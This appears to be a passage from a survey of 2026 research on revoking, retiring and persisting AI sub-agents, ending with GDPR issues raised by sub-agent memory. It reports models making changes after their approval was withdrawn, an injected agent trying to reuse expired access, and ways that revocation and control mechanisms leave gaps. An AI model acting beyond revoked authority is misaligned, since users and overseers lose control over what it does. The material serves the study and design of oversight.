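"Root-scoped" means that quiescence applies to one approval, so the sub-agents may still be working for someone else. Quiescence also doesn't mean that the task is complete or that anyone has undone its effects. For example, an invoice marked as paid at 10:08 stays that way.

### The procedure, step by step

In the example, the procedure would work like this:

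1. At 10:10 the issuer retires version 1 of the approval. It will no longer create or widen credentials under that version. The same record fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent.
2. The system finds everything that relies on version 1, including the three credentials, the two sub-agents and the queued job.
3. Each service sets up its fence. Suppose the accounting system does so at 10:10:04. A payment that it accepted at 10:10:02 stands, and gets a receipt. From then on the accounting system refuses anything under version 1.
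4. The services account for messages that have passed between them. Each message has its own number and must end as accepted, refused or expired.
5. Each service signs a report on its fence, its receipts and any work still open.
6. A checker combines the reports into one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that everything is accounted for, "Not-Quiescent" that something is still open, and "Indeterminate" that information is missing or contradictory. Only the first earns a certificate, and a timeout never counts as success.

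The user could therefore have an answer well before 10:40. If the queue runs jobs under its own account, it has to record the approval for each job, or the fence can't identify the job as version 1.

The fourth step is there because two accurate reports can together miss a job in transit. The sub-agent's host may report that it has no work left just after sending a job to the queue, and the queue may report that it is empty just before the job arrives.

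An agent may still have one person's approval after another person withdraws theirs. Suppose a colleague has also authorised the second sub-agent to mark the same invoices as paid. Zhu and Wang allow the job to continue if the system makes a fresh decision under the colleague's approval and moves the job to that approval in one step, without changing or widening what the job will do. If the job needed both approvals from the start, it can't continue with one. The colleague's general trust in the sub-agent isn't enough either, because the job could then keep using the user's revoked authority under the colleague's name.

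### What Zhu and Wang assume and prove

The procedure depends on a lot of cooperation. Nine of Zhu and Wang's eleven assumptions are about safety:

- The issuer handles every new or wider grant.
- Nobody can forge the records.
- The cut is permanent and happens in one step.
- Every carrier has a record of the approval that it relies on.
- Every sink enforces its fence and can list what it accepted.
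- The list of services is complete.
- Every message has exactly one recorded outcome.
- A switch to another approval happens in one step.
- A crash can't undo any of this.

The other two are that every service eventually responds and that the amount of work to finish is limited. They matter only for proving that the procedure ends.

Under the safety assumptions, Zhu and Wang prove that a certificate is never wrong. A sink can't have accepted an action under version 1 after its fence, because it is assumed to enforce the fence, and any such action would also appear in its records and prevent the certificate. An action before the fence must have a receipt. The issuer refuses to make new credentials under version 1. They also prove that the order in which reports arrive doesn't matter, that a crash or a repeated message can't turn a failure into a success, and that revoking an unrelated approval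 doesn't affect the certificate.

Another proof shows that no checker can reliably tell whether a service has finished its work if the service neither lists its pending work nor offers a fence. From outside, a service with nothing left to do looks the same as one with a delayed task that still works. A checker that answers "Quiescent" could therefore be wrong, so the only safe answer is "Indeterminate", even when the work really is over. A company whose agents use even one such service could wait indefinitely for a certificate.

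The experiments are much narrower than the proofs. Zhu and Wang ran 17 cases on a local test system, with a simple worker program and no outside services. In the most important cases, the worker confirmed a cancellation and then tried to carry out an action that it had already scheduled:

| What happened before the late action | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cancellation and a cut, but no fence | 1 of 1 |
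| Cancellation, a cut and a fence | 0 of 2 |

The fence also held in one case after a restart, and in another where a process had opened the records before the cut. All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified. A separately written checker gave the same results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered. These results are good evidence that the test system follows the design, and that a cut needs a fence to stop work already scheduled. They don't show whether real services would meet the assumptions or how long those services would take.

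Zhu and Wang describe a related proposal, Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), which sets out what someone should be able to show before calling an agent closed. The evidence covers the agent's authority, running work, commitments and operational state, and a verifier compares it with a written specification. Lee's method doesn't shut anything down, but Zhu and Wang's procedure could produce some of the evidence for a verifier like Lee's to check.

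### Which agents should lose access?

A plain cascade treats delegation as a family tree in which every agent has one parent. Liu and colleagues argue that this is often wrong for AI agents, because several parents may share a specialist. They draw the agents as points and each delegation as an arrow, and call the whole drawing *G*. If reach(*G*) is the set of agents that can trace their authority back to a trusted starting point, then withdrawing the delegation *e* should remove this set:

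*T* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

The sign \ means "without", so the agents that should lose access are those that had a path to the starting point before the withdrawal and have none after it.

Suppose A and B both delegate to C, and C delegates to D. If A withdraws its delegation, C and D should keep their access, because B still authorises C. A cascade that revokes everything downstream of A would cut off both. If A is instead C's only parent and D belongs to another company, a cascade limited to the records of A's company would stop C but leave D with access.

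Withdrawing several delegations at once can also leave agents with access they should have lost. If A and B both withdraw from C, a system that checks each withdrawal separately would find that C still has the other parent, and so would revoke nobody's access. In tests on random networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

Liu and colleagues also replayed 1,960 withdrawals in workflows they built with LangGraph. The cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of them, and the cascade limited to one company did so in 49.0%. VERA was right every time because its formula defines the right answer. The percentages also depend on how much sharing the researchers put into their workflows, but they found multiple parents in 31 of 47 workflow graphs from other people's applications, so the problem isn't confined to their own examples.

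VERA assumes that any one valid path is enough, so it would need a different formula for work that requires two approvals. It also doesn't specify how each service receives notice of a revocation. In the 10:10 example, VERA could identify all three agents at once, but the accounting system would still need to receive that notice. VERA also doesn't cover jobs already in a queue.

### Taking access back when a step ends

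The user in the example had to notice a mistake before revoking anything. PORTICO, the system presented in *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), removes access automatically when the reason for it has passed. It sits between a coding agent's model and its tools. For each task, somebody writes down what the agent can use at the start, what else it may request, and which event ends the extra access.

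In one task, an agent has to add a time limit to two parts of a program. It starts with access to the first file and its tests, and requests access to the second file when needed. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws access to the second file. The harness runs the tests itself, so the model's access doesn't depend on whether it says it has finished. The file's name and contents may still be in the model's context, but the agent can no longer open or change the file.

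Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same access at the same moments but never took it back. When the agent tried to reread a file after the step had ended, PORTICO refused in all 10 runs and the other version allowed it in all 10. This test shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure how often agents would misuse old access. In a follow-up, a model that received a malicious instruction after the step had ended tried to reuse its old access to change files, alter version-control data or contact a server. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the version without revocation allowed all six.

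Agents finished less of their work with PORTICO. On one set of tasks, they completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 of 185 under a fixed list of permissions. Agents that were given less access at the start and couldn't request more succeeded only 21% of the time. In additional tests on real programs, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when they kept their access. Some runs failed because access ended too early or because agents didn't ask for it again.

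The same approach would suit sub-agents, with each one losing its access when its run ends. By contrast, according to *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), when a user gives a persistent approval, Codex saves the beginning of the approved command as a rule and then allows matching commands in later sessions and other projects without asking. The rule doesn't include the original task, project or reason, so someone who finds it months later can't tell whether the reason still applies.

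### Checking at the moment an action takes effect

PORTICO can still miss a call it has already allowed if the access ends before the call takes effect. The test system avoided this by handling one request at a time. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, deals with the gap by having the service check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step.

In a system called CommitGate, the service needs one complete justification for the exact action. The approval must still be in force, the facts it depended on must still be true, any earlier steps must be finished, the request must match what the person approved, and nobody may have cancelled that branch of the work. An agent can't combine parts of two approvals. Suppose someone approved a change to version 7 of a support ticket, but the ticket is now at version 8, and someone has revoked the approval for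 version 8. The first approval is still in force and version 8 is current, so a service that checked these facts separately might allow the change even though no current approval covers version 8.

Actual products have had similar faults. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security problems, since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with different arguments. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a relevant change, such as somebody rewriting the approved script. Thirteen of the 17 were in OpenClaw, so the sample is weak evidence about agents in general.

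Perhaps a good agent would stop by itself if it knew that its approval had gone. To find out, Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which the owner withdrew approval or changed something it depended on partway through. The instructions told the models to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, but the service didn't enforce this. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change:

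| Model | No notice | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity risks blocked the rest of Fable's runs.)

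Clearly notifying the agent of a change works well for the stronger models. Giving it a way to check for changes is much less reliable, because most of the models often didn't check. A notice can also come too late. In tests with the LangChain framework, the owner made a change after the model had requested an action, and the model had no further turn before the action ran. All 28 actions ran without valid approval. In the matching tests with CommitGate, the adapter refused all 28.

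An agent's work can still be useful after a refusal. In 12 coding runs, the owner silently revoked permission to publish to a live site. The stronger models had been told to use a separately approved test site if they were refused, and they did so in 11 of the runs. When the service checked only that the published version hadn't changed, all 12 revoked updates went live. The code passed its tests, so the finished work alone would not have revealed the problem.

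Checking an approval and acting on it in one step is harder when one company stores the approvals and another makes the change. CommitGate then has the approval service issue a short-lived reservation, valid for one exact action, which the service making the change uses up. The reservation can remain valid after the user revokes the approval. If it lasts *τ* seconds and each service's clock may be wrong by up to *ε* seconds, the action could still happen up to *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after the reservation was issued. For example, a ten-second reservation issued at 10:09:58 could allow a payment at 10:10:07, even though the user revoked the approval at 10:10:00.

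Very short reservations cause other problems. When 16 workers shared one client program, almost none of their actions finished within a tenth of a second. Giving each worker its own client program raised the share that did to about 96%, as long as the workers weren't all trying to change the same thing.

The whole process, including the checks, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro found that CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average, but compared it with a simpler checker, so the result doesn't show how much time a service would save by not checking at all. Fifty milliseconds hardly matters when an agent marks an invoice as paid. The delay could add up for an agent that reads thousands of records, so in the 10:10 example it would make sense to use five-minute credentials for reading and a fresh check for every payment. The sub-agent that only reads could then continue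 for up to five minutes, and the job at 10:40 would fail if the accounting system checked the user's approval and not just the queue's account.

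## Two designs for an agent's lifetime: ending with the parent or persisting

Taking away an agent's access limits the harm it can do, but somebody still has to decide when the agent itself should end. Researchers published two opposite answers in 2026. In one, a sub-agent should get its authority from its parent and lose it no later than its parent does. In the other, an agent should keep running for as long as it has something to look after, even if its model, harness and computer all change.

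### A grant and a budget from the parent

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that ties every child agent to its parent. The Amazon team wrote the harness in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about programs.

Each agent in L3M has a grant that lists what it may do, such as which folders it can change and which websites it can reach. A person writes the first agent's grant, and no agent can widen its own. When an agent asks to create a child, the harness refuses the request if the child's proposed grant includes anything the parent doesn't have. It doesn't trim the grant to fit, so a parent never gets a child with less access than it asked for.

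The grant also controls whether an agent can create children and whether those children can persist. It may limit the agent to children that end when the call that created them returns. A person can therefore allow sub-agents for a job without allowing any of them to outlast it.

The budget works like a loan. L3M counts it in model calls, and a parent can lend only what it has left. Suppose a person gives a finance agent 100 calls:

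| Step | Finance agent | Invoice checker | Supplier checker | Ledger reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finance agent starts | 100 | – | – | – |
| It lends 40 calls to one child and 30 to another | 30 | 40 | 30 | – |
| The invoice checker lends 15 to a child of its own | 30 | 25 | 30 | 15 |
| The ledger reader makes 10 calls | 30 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| The ledger reader retires | 30 | 30 | 30 | – |

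The last row assumes that a child returns only its unused calls. The finance agent still couldn't create another child with 35 calls, because it has only 30 to lend, although the three agents have 90 between them.

### Retiring a whole branch

When the finance agent retires, the harness also retires everything below it, starting with the deepest agent. Retirement deletes each agent's grant and working folder, so nothing can run as that agent again. The agent's messages and its own copy of its role stay until a later step, which L3M calls collecting. Its finished work and the full log of its sessions stay even after collecting.

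This order seems sensible because authority ends at once, while the records an investigator would need remain. In the invented case of the code reviewer, Claude Code had already deleted the transcript that explained the misleading note. But keeping the log also preserves any secret or false claim in it. A parent can read its descendants' logs, so old information can still reach a new child.

An L3M agent can stop running without retiring. It can sleep, with no active process, while its child keeps working. The child is then an orphaned sub-agent in the ordinary sense, but its parent still exists in the records and wakes when the child sends it a message.

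A parent can also set a wake-up condition that the child's model can't remove. For example, a planner can have the harness wake every worker whenever the project's main code changes. This could help with the late corrections that Cai and colleagues worried about, though the child can still ignore what it learns.

### What the proofs cover

A proof checked in Lean shows that a child's grant lies within its parent's when the harness creates the child. A grandparent can later give the child something that the parent lacks. But agents' later grants can't take any descendant beyond the first agent's grant, except by giving it access to its ancestors' own work branches and mailboxes. The proof doesn't cover grants by a person, who can grant more at any time.

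The budget proof covers one round of loans. If a parent has a limit of *p*, lends *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, and has *p*′ left, then

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *p*′ ≤ *p*.

In the example, 40 + 30 + 30 ≤ 100. The proof does not cover returned calls. If a bug returned all 15 of the invoice checker's calls instead of the 5 unused ones, the agents could make 110 calls in total, and the theorem would still be true.

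The rule about retiring a whole branch isn't among L3M's main theorems, and no theorem covers a whole session. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the separate checks work together, but they haven't proved it.

They also say what a grant can't control. An agent that can read a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish, and retiring the agent afterwards doesn't make the key secret again. L3M can undo an edit to a file but not a request that has already reached another company. If the agent crashes just after sending such a request, someone may have to ask that company whether it went through.

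Copied information is easiest to contain when a child has almost no way to pass it on. Eisenach and colleagues give an example that is close to the best use for a sub-agent that ends immediately. An agent needs to know whether a bug report on a public page describes a certain fault. A program fetches the page and gives it to a new sub-agent with an empty grant. The sub-agent must answer yes, no or unclear, and the program treats any other reply as unclear. Three possible answers carry at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information. A malicious page can cause a wrong answer, but it can't send the parent an instruction. The harness then discards the sub-agent, so text from one page can't affect how the next page is read.

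L3M's limits reduce the number of tasks it solves, though the available test is more informative about tools than about agents' lifetimes. On 37 computer tasks, all run with Claude Opus 5, Claude Code without permission checks solved 59.5% within three attempts. L3M solved 41.7% with a shell and no reviewer, and 27.0% with only tools whose effects it could undo or whose reach the grant had limited in advance. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap with Claude Code mainly to a harness that they hadn't yet tuned.

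### An idle specialist and an exited one

A parent that wants to end its children first has to know which of them are still there. A child that has returned its answer may have ended, or it may be waiting for more work. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentEvolver*, make the difference explicit by giving each agent process one of six states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NEW | The process exists but hasn't started work |
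| RUNNING | It is working |
| IDLE | It is alive and waiting for work |
| SUSPENDED | The harness has kept it but won't let it continue |
| STOPPING | It is cleaning up and notifying others |
| EXITED | It has ended |

An agent always goes through STOPPING before it exits. For example, a specialist that has sent its report hasn't exited if one of its operations is still writing to a shared file. A parent must stop its children and wait for them to clean up before it reports its own exit. If the cleanup misses a deadline, the harness keeps the unfinished processes and their errors visible. By contrast, when Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, it removed a task from the list while the task's process was still running.

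AgentEvolver also deals with the problem Khan found in agent frameworks, where a cancelled tool could keep running in its own thread. AgentEvolver waits for such a tool to finish before it lets another agent use the same file. It still can't determine by itself whether an interrupted request to an outside service took effect.

In AgentEvolver, a parent and all its descendants draw on one budget, rather than the parent lending each child a fixed amount. If an idle specialist is used again later, that work also counts against the budget, so the accounts include the resources used by keeping it. When the harness can't determine how much an interrupted request used, it counts an estimate rather than zero.

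A specialist that keeps running can also fail to pick up a change to its role. In one project, a revised prompt had no effect on the running agent. The system withdrew that revision and later kept another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing what the running agent does as well as checking its file.

### The case for an agent that persists

Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agents in the Large* that some necessary work doesn't belong to any single task. Preparing a report has a definite result, but correcting the format for all future reports is what they call a lifecycle task, because it maintains something that later tasks will share. An agent that exists only to prepare one report has little reason to correct the format for later ones.

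Their main example is a computing cluster where a user trains an AI model, tests it, prepares new data and then trains a model of a different type. Each job succeeds, but the fault-monitoring system is set up for the first type of model, so its baseline for normal behavior may be wrong for the second. No agent working on a single job has been asked to check for this mismatch. A persistent agent could compare the plan for the next job with the monitoring settings and update them in time.

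Dou and colleagues propose checking the lasting changes that agents make. Suppose an expenses website changes its layout and an agent's saved procedure stops working. The agent revises the procedure and submits a test expense report. Before the new version replaces the old one, a separate review tests it on the types of report that worked before. If the revision fails, the agent goes back to the old procedure.

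Dou and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how much such an agent would help. They also accept that saved context can go out of date. Their argument doesn't require every worker to persist. In their design, temporary runs carry out the maintenance, while a lasting core notices changes and decides what needs doing. A new agent that starts every week with good records might notice the same mismatch. The argument therefore supports giving someone continuing responsibility for shared conditions more strongly than it supports keeping old sub-agents.

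Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, argue for persistence on the grounds of continuity. They define a persistent agent by its identity (such as its name, relationships and values), its memory, and its "body", meaning its code, prompts and tools. The model, harness, computer and chat accounts are all replaceable. Someone who has worked with an agent for a year could then change suppliers without losing what it has learned or its unfinished jobs.

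On this view, an agent is distinct from its chat transcripts. Facts, promises and unfinished work enter its memory only when the agent saves them under its rules, so it can persist while most of its old conversations disappear.

### Restart, resume, migrate, replicate and fork

People often use "resume" or "fork" for quite different operations. Zhao and Zhao separate them according to what happens to the agent:

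| Operation | What happens | What should carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | The process starts again in the same place | Identity, memory, code and unfinished tasks |
| Resume | Someone reopens a session or a queued task | The same saved state, with the history or progress of that work |
| Migrate | The agent moves to another model, harness, computer or chat service | Identity, memory, code and unfinished tasks, but not the old sessions |
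| Replicate | A second copy starts from the same saved state | Everything in that state, but not an exclusive right to act |
| Fork | Someone starts an independent agent from the first | Code can carry over; the new agent has its own identity and private memory |

L3M uses "fork" differently. Its forks get the original agent's transcript up to a chosen point, a copy of that agent's role, and a grant no wider than the original's. A user therefore can't tell from the word alone whether the new agent receives private information.

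Migration is the hardest of the five because two computers may have a working copy at once. Zhao and Zhao's procedure goes like this:

1. Stop taking new work and block the old copy from acting.
2. Save the agent's identity, memory, code version and unfinished tasks.
3. Check the saved state and whether the new setup can do the work.
4. Connect the new model, accounts and credentials.
5. Load the saved state into new sessions.
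6. Check the result, give the new copy the right to act, settle any action whose outcome is uncertain, and continue.

A move can also change the agent's abilities. Zhao and Zhao want any missing ability to be visible and any new one to require someone's authorisation. An agent that moves to a computer full of customer files shouldn't get access to them just because they are there.

The researchers moved an existing agent between two computers, from Codex to Claude Code and from Slack to Telegram. The agent kept its identity, memory, code version and 22 old task numbers. In a later study, all five simple arithmetic tasks survived a round trip between Codex and another AI system, Muse. In a separate case, the researchers killed a worker before it replied. The task continued from its saved state, the system rejected a reply with the killed worker's request number, and the task finished only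 once.

These are small, supervised tests of whether state can survive a move. They don't show that the agent behaves the same way with a new model, or that keeping it was worth the effort.

### Two copies with the same name

Suppose the invoice checker is running on server A when the connection fails. The operator thinks the checker has crashed and starts a copy on server B from the last saved state. Both copies have the same name, memory and list of invoices to pay. When server A reconnects, each has an equally good claim to be the invoice checker, and both may pay the same invoice.

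Both copies have the same name, so the name can't be used to decide which one may act. A lease, which is a right to act that expires after a set time unless the holder renews it, can help. The copy on server B could wait for A's lease to expire before acting. But server A might check its lease, freeze for a minute and then send the payment after the lease has expired.

A fencing number protects against this. The number goes up each time the right to act passes to another copy. If server A has number 7 and B has number 8, the accounting system rejects anything marked 7 once it has received the number 8, however long A was frozen. Zhu and Wang's fence works similarly, but it ends an approval instead of determining which copy may act. An operator could also let both copies act if someone has decided in advance how to divide the work.

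Zhao and Zhao use fencing numbers within each installation. When an agent moves between computers, the software blocks the old copy and gives the new one a higher number. But the two computers don't share a lock, so the operator has to make sure only one copy is active. Outside services such as Slack don't check the numbers, so a stray copy with a working Slack credential could keep sending messages until someone revoked the credential.

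### Cloudflare's long-lived children

Cloudflare recommends its child agents for a user who has a growing collection of chats, documents or projects, each with its own agent. The parent requests a child by type and name. The first request creates the child, which has its own private database, and later requests for the same type and name return that same child.

A child's name still works after the child is deleted, though. A program that uses it gets a blank child with no record of earlier decisions, and no warning that they are missing. To prevent this, the parent can check its register of children first and refuse outside requests for any name that isn't there.

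The register lists each child's type, name and creation time, but not when the child was last used, so a developer who wants to find forgotten children has to record last use separately.

Deleting a child also deletes that child's own children. A child can also delete itself, in which case the parent cancels the child's schedules, removes it from the register and wipes its data. For a deletion that the parent starts, Cloudflare mentions stopping the child and wiping its data, but not cancelling its schedules. The platform may well cancel them too, but a developer should test this, because Cloudflare stores the schedules with the top-level parent, and a leftover one might wake the child with no data.

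Longer workflows need similar care. The child records them in its own database, which deletion wipes, so the safe order is to end the workflows before deleting the child. To make that possible, the developer has to build a control into the child in advance. Cloudflare's deletion removes more than L3M's retirement does, so it leaves less information for anyone who later needs to know what the child did.

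### What persistence gains and what it costs

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) directly compared persistent and fresh agents in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. In one version, the agent kept its session and files from one problem to the next. In the other, it started each problem with a new session and an empty workspace. The comparison covers 32 problems per agent, excluding the first in each series.

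To measure speed and quality together, they averaged the agent's best score so far over the whole time allowed:

*U* = (1/*B*) ∫₀ᴮ best(*t*) d*t*

Here *B* is the time allowed and best(*t*) is the best score by time *t*. The score is zero until the agent has a working solution. An agent that reaches 80 points after 6 of the 30 minutes and never improves gets 80 × 24/30 = 64. If it takes 15 minutes to reach 80, it gets 40.

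| Agent's model | Gain in this average | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Persistence gave the agents a head start, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up clearly better. The persistent agents' average lead fell from 24.0 points a quarter of the way through to 1.2 at the deadline. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 each had a first working solution about nine minutes sooner. Once Qin and colleagues adjusted for how early and how good the first solution was, no agent had any advantage left, so persistence didn't generally make the agents better at improving their work.

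Most of these results come from one pair of runs. In repeated runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain in the average varied by up to 7.14 points, so the smaller gains in the table are uncertain. Some persistent agents did worse on a problem because they applied an earlier lesson too broadly.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found that coding agents made faster early progress when a series of new sessions took over the code than when one agent resumed the same conversation every time it stopped. The agents rebuilt three existing programs over many hours, and the early advantage appeared on all three, with both generations of model tested. Later the two arrangements mostly converged, although in one case the new sessions ended clearly ahead. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to "context rot": as its conversation grew, the resumed agent kept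 making small edits to the same code with little improvement.

The two findings are compatible because Qin and colleagues' fresh agents lost both their files and their conversation, while Lyu and colleagues' new sessions kept the code. Finished work may therefore be worth keeping even when the conversation that produced it isn't. The tasks also differed, so an experiment that removed only the files or only the conversation would be a better test.

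*AgentFactory* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit from keeping finished work. Its system saves successful sub-agents as small programs. The system worked on 15 tasks, then on 15 similar ones. On the second batch, with Claude Opus 4.6, the main agent wrote an average of 2,971 tokens per task, compared with 7,022 for an agent that started from scratch. With Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3,862 and 7,029. Sonnet had used about 2,300 extra tokens per task on the first batch, and it took about 11 tasks of the second batch to save that many. These counts leave out the sub-agents' own tokens, so the real saving may be smaller. Saving written lessons instead of programs helped Opus a little but made Sonnet use more tokens than starting from scratch.

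AgentEvolver's results point the same way but are harder to interpret. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that an agent that could revise and keep its own tools and methods solved 600 of 731 programming tasks, compared with 578 without that ability. The configuration they describe had only one agent, and they lack the records needed to compare the full costs.

Both designs also use extra tokens. According to *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), repeating background for a new sub-agent raises the total number of tokens but keeps the longest single context shorter. A persistent agent uses extra tokens to reread its old history. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates how much of this rereading is unnecessary by replaying recorded sessions and giving each part of the work only the history it depended on. This saved 8% of input tokens in the shortest tasks and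 33% in the longest, so a fresh start saves little on a short task.

An agent that keeps its memory may still use it poorly. In *MemoryArena* (2026), every method tested became less successful as the work depended on more earlier sessions. When a task needed exact details, such as the time of a booked activity, looking up the original records worked better than using condensed notes.

In these experiments, no approval expired and no user withdrew an instruction between tasks, so they measure the gains from persistence but not the risk illustrated by the invoice checker. L3M's form of retirement would keep much of the gain and remove some of that risk, because it preserves the work and the log but ends the grant. The parent still has to choose what to tell the next child, though, and could pass on the old sentence about Harrow Paper along with the notes on the ledger.

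## Data protection law and the personal data a sub-agent keeps

When a sub-agent keeps a note about a person, data protection law limits what a company may do with it, even if the note would be useful for the next task. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the UK has its own version with largely the same rules. Neither mentions agents, but both cover storing personal data as well as using it, so they apply even to personal data in a memory file that no agent has opened for months.

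### Four rules from the GDPR

Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified. These rules matter most for a sub-agent that outlasts its task:

- **Purpose limitation** (Article 5(1)(b)): an organisation must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and can't later use it in a way that is incompatible with them.
- **Data minimisation** (Article 5(1)(c)): the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose.
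- **Storage limitation** (Article 5(1)(e)): an organisation can't keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days.
- **Right to erasure** (Article 17): people can have their data deleted in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs it or has used it unlawfully. The exceptions include data that the organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to deal with a legal claim.

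Health data has extra protection. Article 9 forbids organisations to use it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or an employer's duties under employment law.

### Who is responsible for a sub-agent

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Only people and organisations can be controllers or processors, so neither a sub-agent nor its parent agent can be one.

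A company that uses an agent to sort job applications remains the data controller even if the agent creates five sub-agents that nobody at the company asked for. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* points out that agents aren't legal entities and that organisations remain responsible even if they want to blame the agent.

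If the sub-agents run on a vendor's service and the vendor handles the data only as the company instructs, the vendor is a processor. Article 28 requires a contract between the two, and the vendor needs the company's authorisation before it brings in another processor, such as a cloud host. Adding a sub-agent on the same service doesn't bring in another processor, but a sub-agent that sends the data to another company's tool may well do so.

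Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, works through several such cases in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). An outside service that analyses personal data for the company is a processor. An insurer that receives patients' details from a clinic's agent is a controller in its own right. A vendor that used the company's transcripts to train its own models would become a controller for that use, because it would be pursuing its own purpose.

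### An invented example: a health note and the staff rota

Suppose a hotel's personnel agent creates a sub-agent in March to sort applications for reception jobs and arrange interviews. An applicant, Ana, writes that she has epilepsy and can't come on Tuesday morning because she is seeing her specialist. The sub-agent saves a note: "Ana has epilepsy. No mornings." Ana gets the job. In June the personnel agent resumes the sub-agent to plan staff rotas, because the sub-agent already has notes on the new receptionists. It gives Ana no early shifts, which pay extra, and nobody tells her why.

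Ana gave the information so that the hotel could arrange an interview. The GDPR allows a new use if it is compatible with the original purpose. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and what the consequences are for the person. Here the data is about her health and the new use costs her money, so the hotel would have a weak case. If the hotel has a good reason to ask a receptionist about her health, such as making her shifts safe, it should ask her for that purpose and rely on an exception in Article 9. The AEPD adds that a company must inform people before it uses their data for a new purpose. In this case the new use began with a message from one agent to another, so nothing prompted a member of staff to inform her.

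Data minimisation was already a problem in March. To arrange the interview, the sub-agent needed only the fact that Tuesday morning was unavailable, without any information about epilepsy. The ICO warns organisations against giving agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future", a reason uncomfortably close to the usual argument for keeping a sub-agent.

Storage limitation would have required the hotel to delete the detail about Tuesday soon after the interview. *Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, suggests that an agent's recurring tasks may justify keeping some data for longer, provided the organisation weighs this against the storage and minimisation rules. This could justify keeping the names of the managers who interview applicants, but it is hard to see how it could justify keeping Ana's diagnosis.

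The note is also inaccurate, because it turns one appointment into a permanent rule. Accuracy is a separate principle under the GDPR. People consulted by the ICO expected a false entry in an agent's memory to affect many later decisions.

### Finding every copy

Suppose Ana learns about the note in July and asks the hotel to erase it. The hotel normally has a month to respond, and it has several places to search:

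| Where a copy may be | How it got there | What the hotel has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent's context | The harness loaded it when the parent resumed the sub-agent | End the session and make sure nobody can resume it with the old history |
| The memory file | The sub-agent saved it | Delete the note and any summary of it |
| The transcript | Ana's message and the note both passed through the session | Delete the relevant part separately, since deleting a note leaves the transcript as it was |
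| Another sub-agent's notes | One agent told another | Search every agent's notes |
| Logs | The hotel's software or the vendor's service recorded the requests | Delete or justify each entry, and instruct the vendor to do the same |

A search for "epilepsy" wouldn't find a note containing only "no mornings". It also isn't enough for the hotel to tell the sub-agent to forget. The AEPD distinguishes turning off an agent's storage from prompting it to disregard what it has stored.

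Even a complete search may leave behind a trace of the note, because the June rota still shows that Ana never works early. A new sub-agent that plans July by copying June will repeat the pattern without having seen the note.

It is better to keep personal data separate from the start. The AEPD suggests dividing an agent's memory by purpose, by case and by user. A sub-agent moved from recruitment to rotas would then start without its notes on applicants. Reid and colleagues propose a separate context for each task and each person served. They also suggest giving agents placeholders instead of real values. A trusted program would fill in the data only after checking that the recipient may have it.

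### What regulators have and haven't settled

Neither regulator rules on a case like Ana's. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO states in its report that the document isn't formal guidance. The ICO calls the report "early thoughts". It planned workshops with industry and new guidance on automated decisions. In its announcement, the ICO (2026) also promised to monitor agents throughout the year.

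The people the ICO consulted disagreed about data minimisation. Some wanted users to choose in advance what an agent can see, perhaps allowing more once it has proved reliable. Others preferred to give it wide access from the start, because an agent with more context learns faster and gives more personalised results. The ICO says the organisation must define its purpose and give the agent access only to the data it needs for that purpose. Doing so is harder for a general-purpose assistant than for a sub-agent with a single job, which is a data protection argument for narrow sub-agents.

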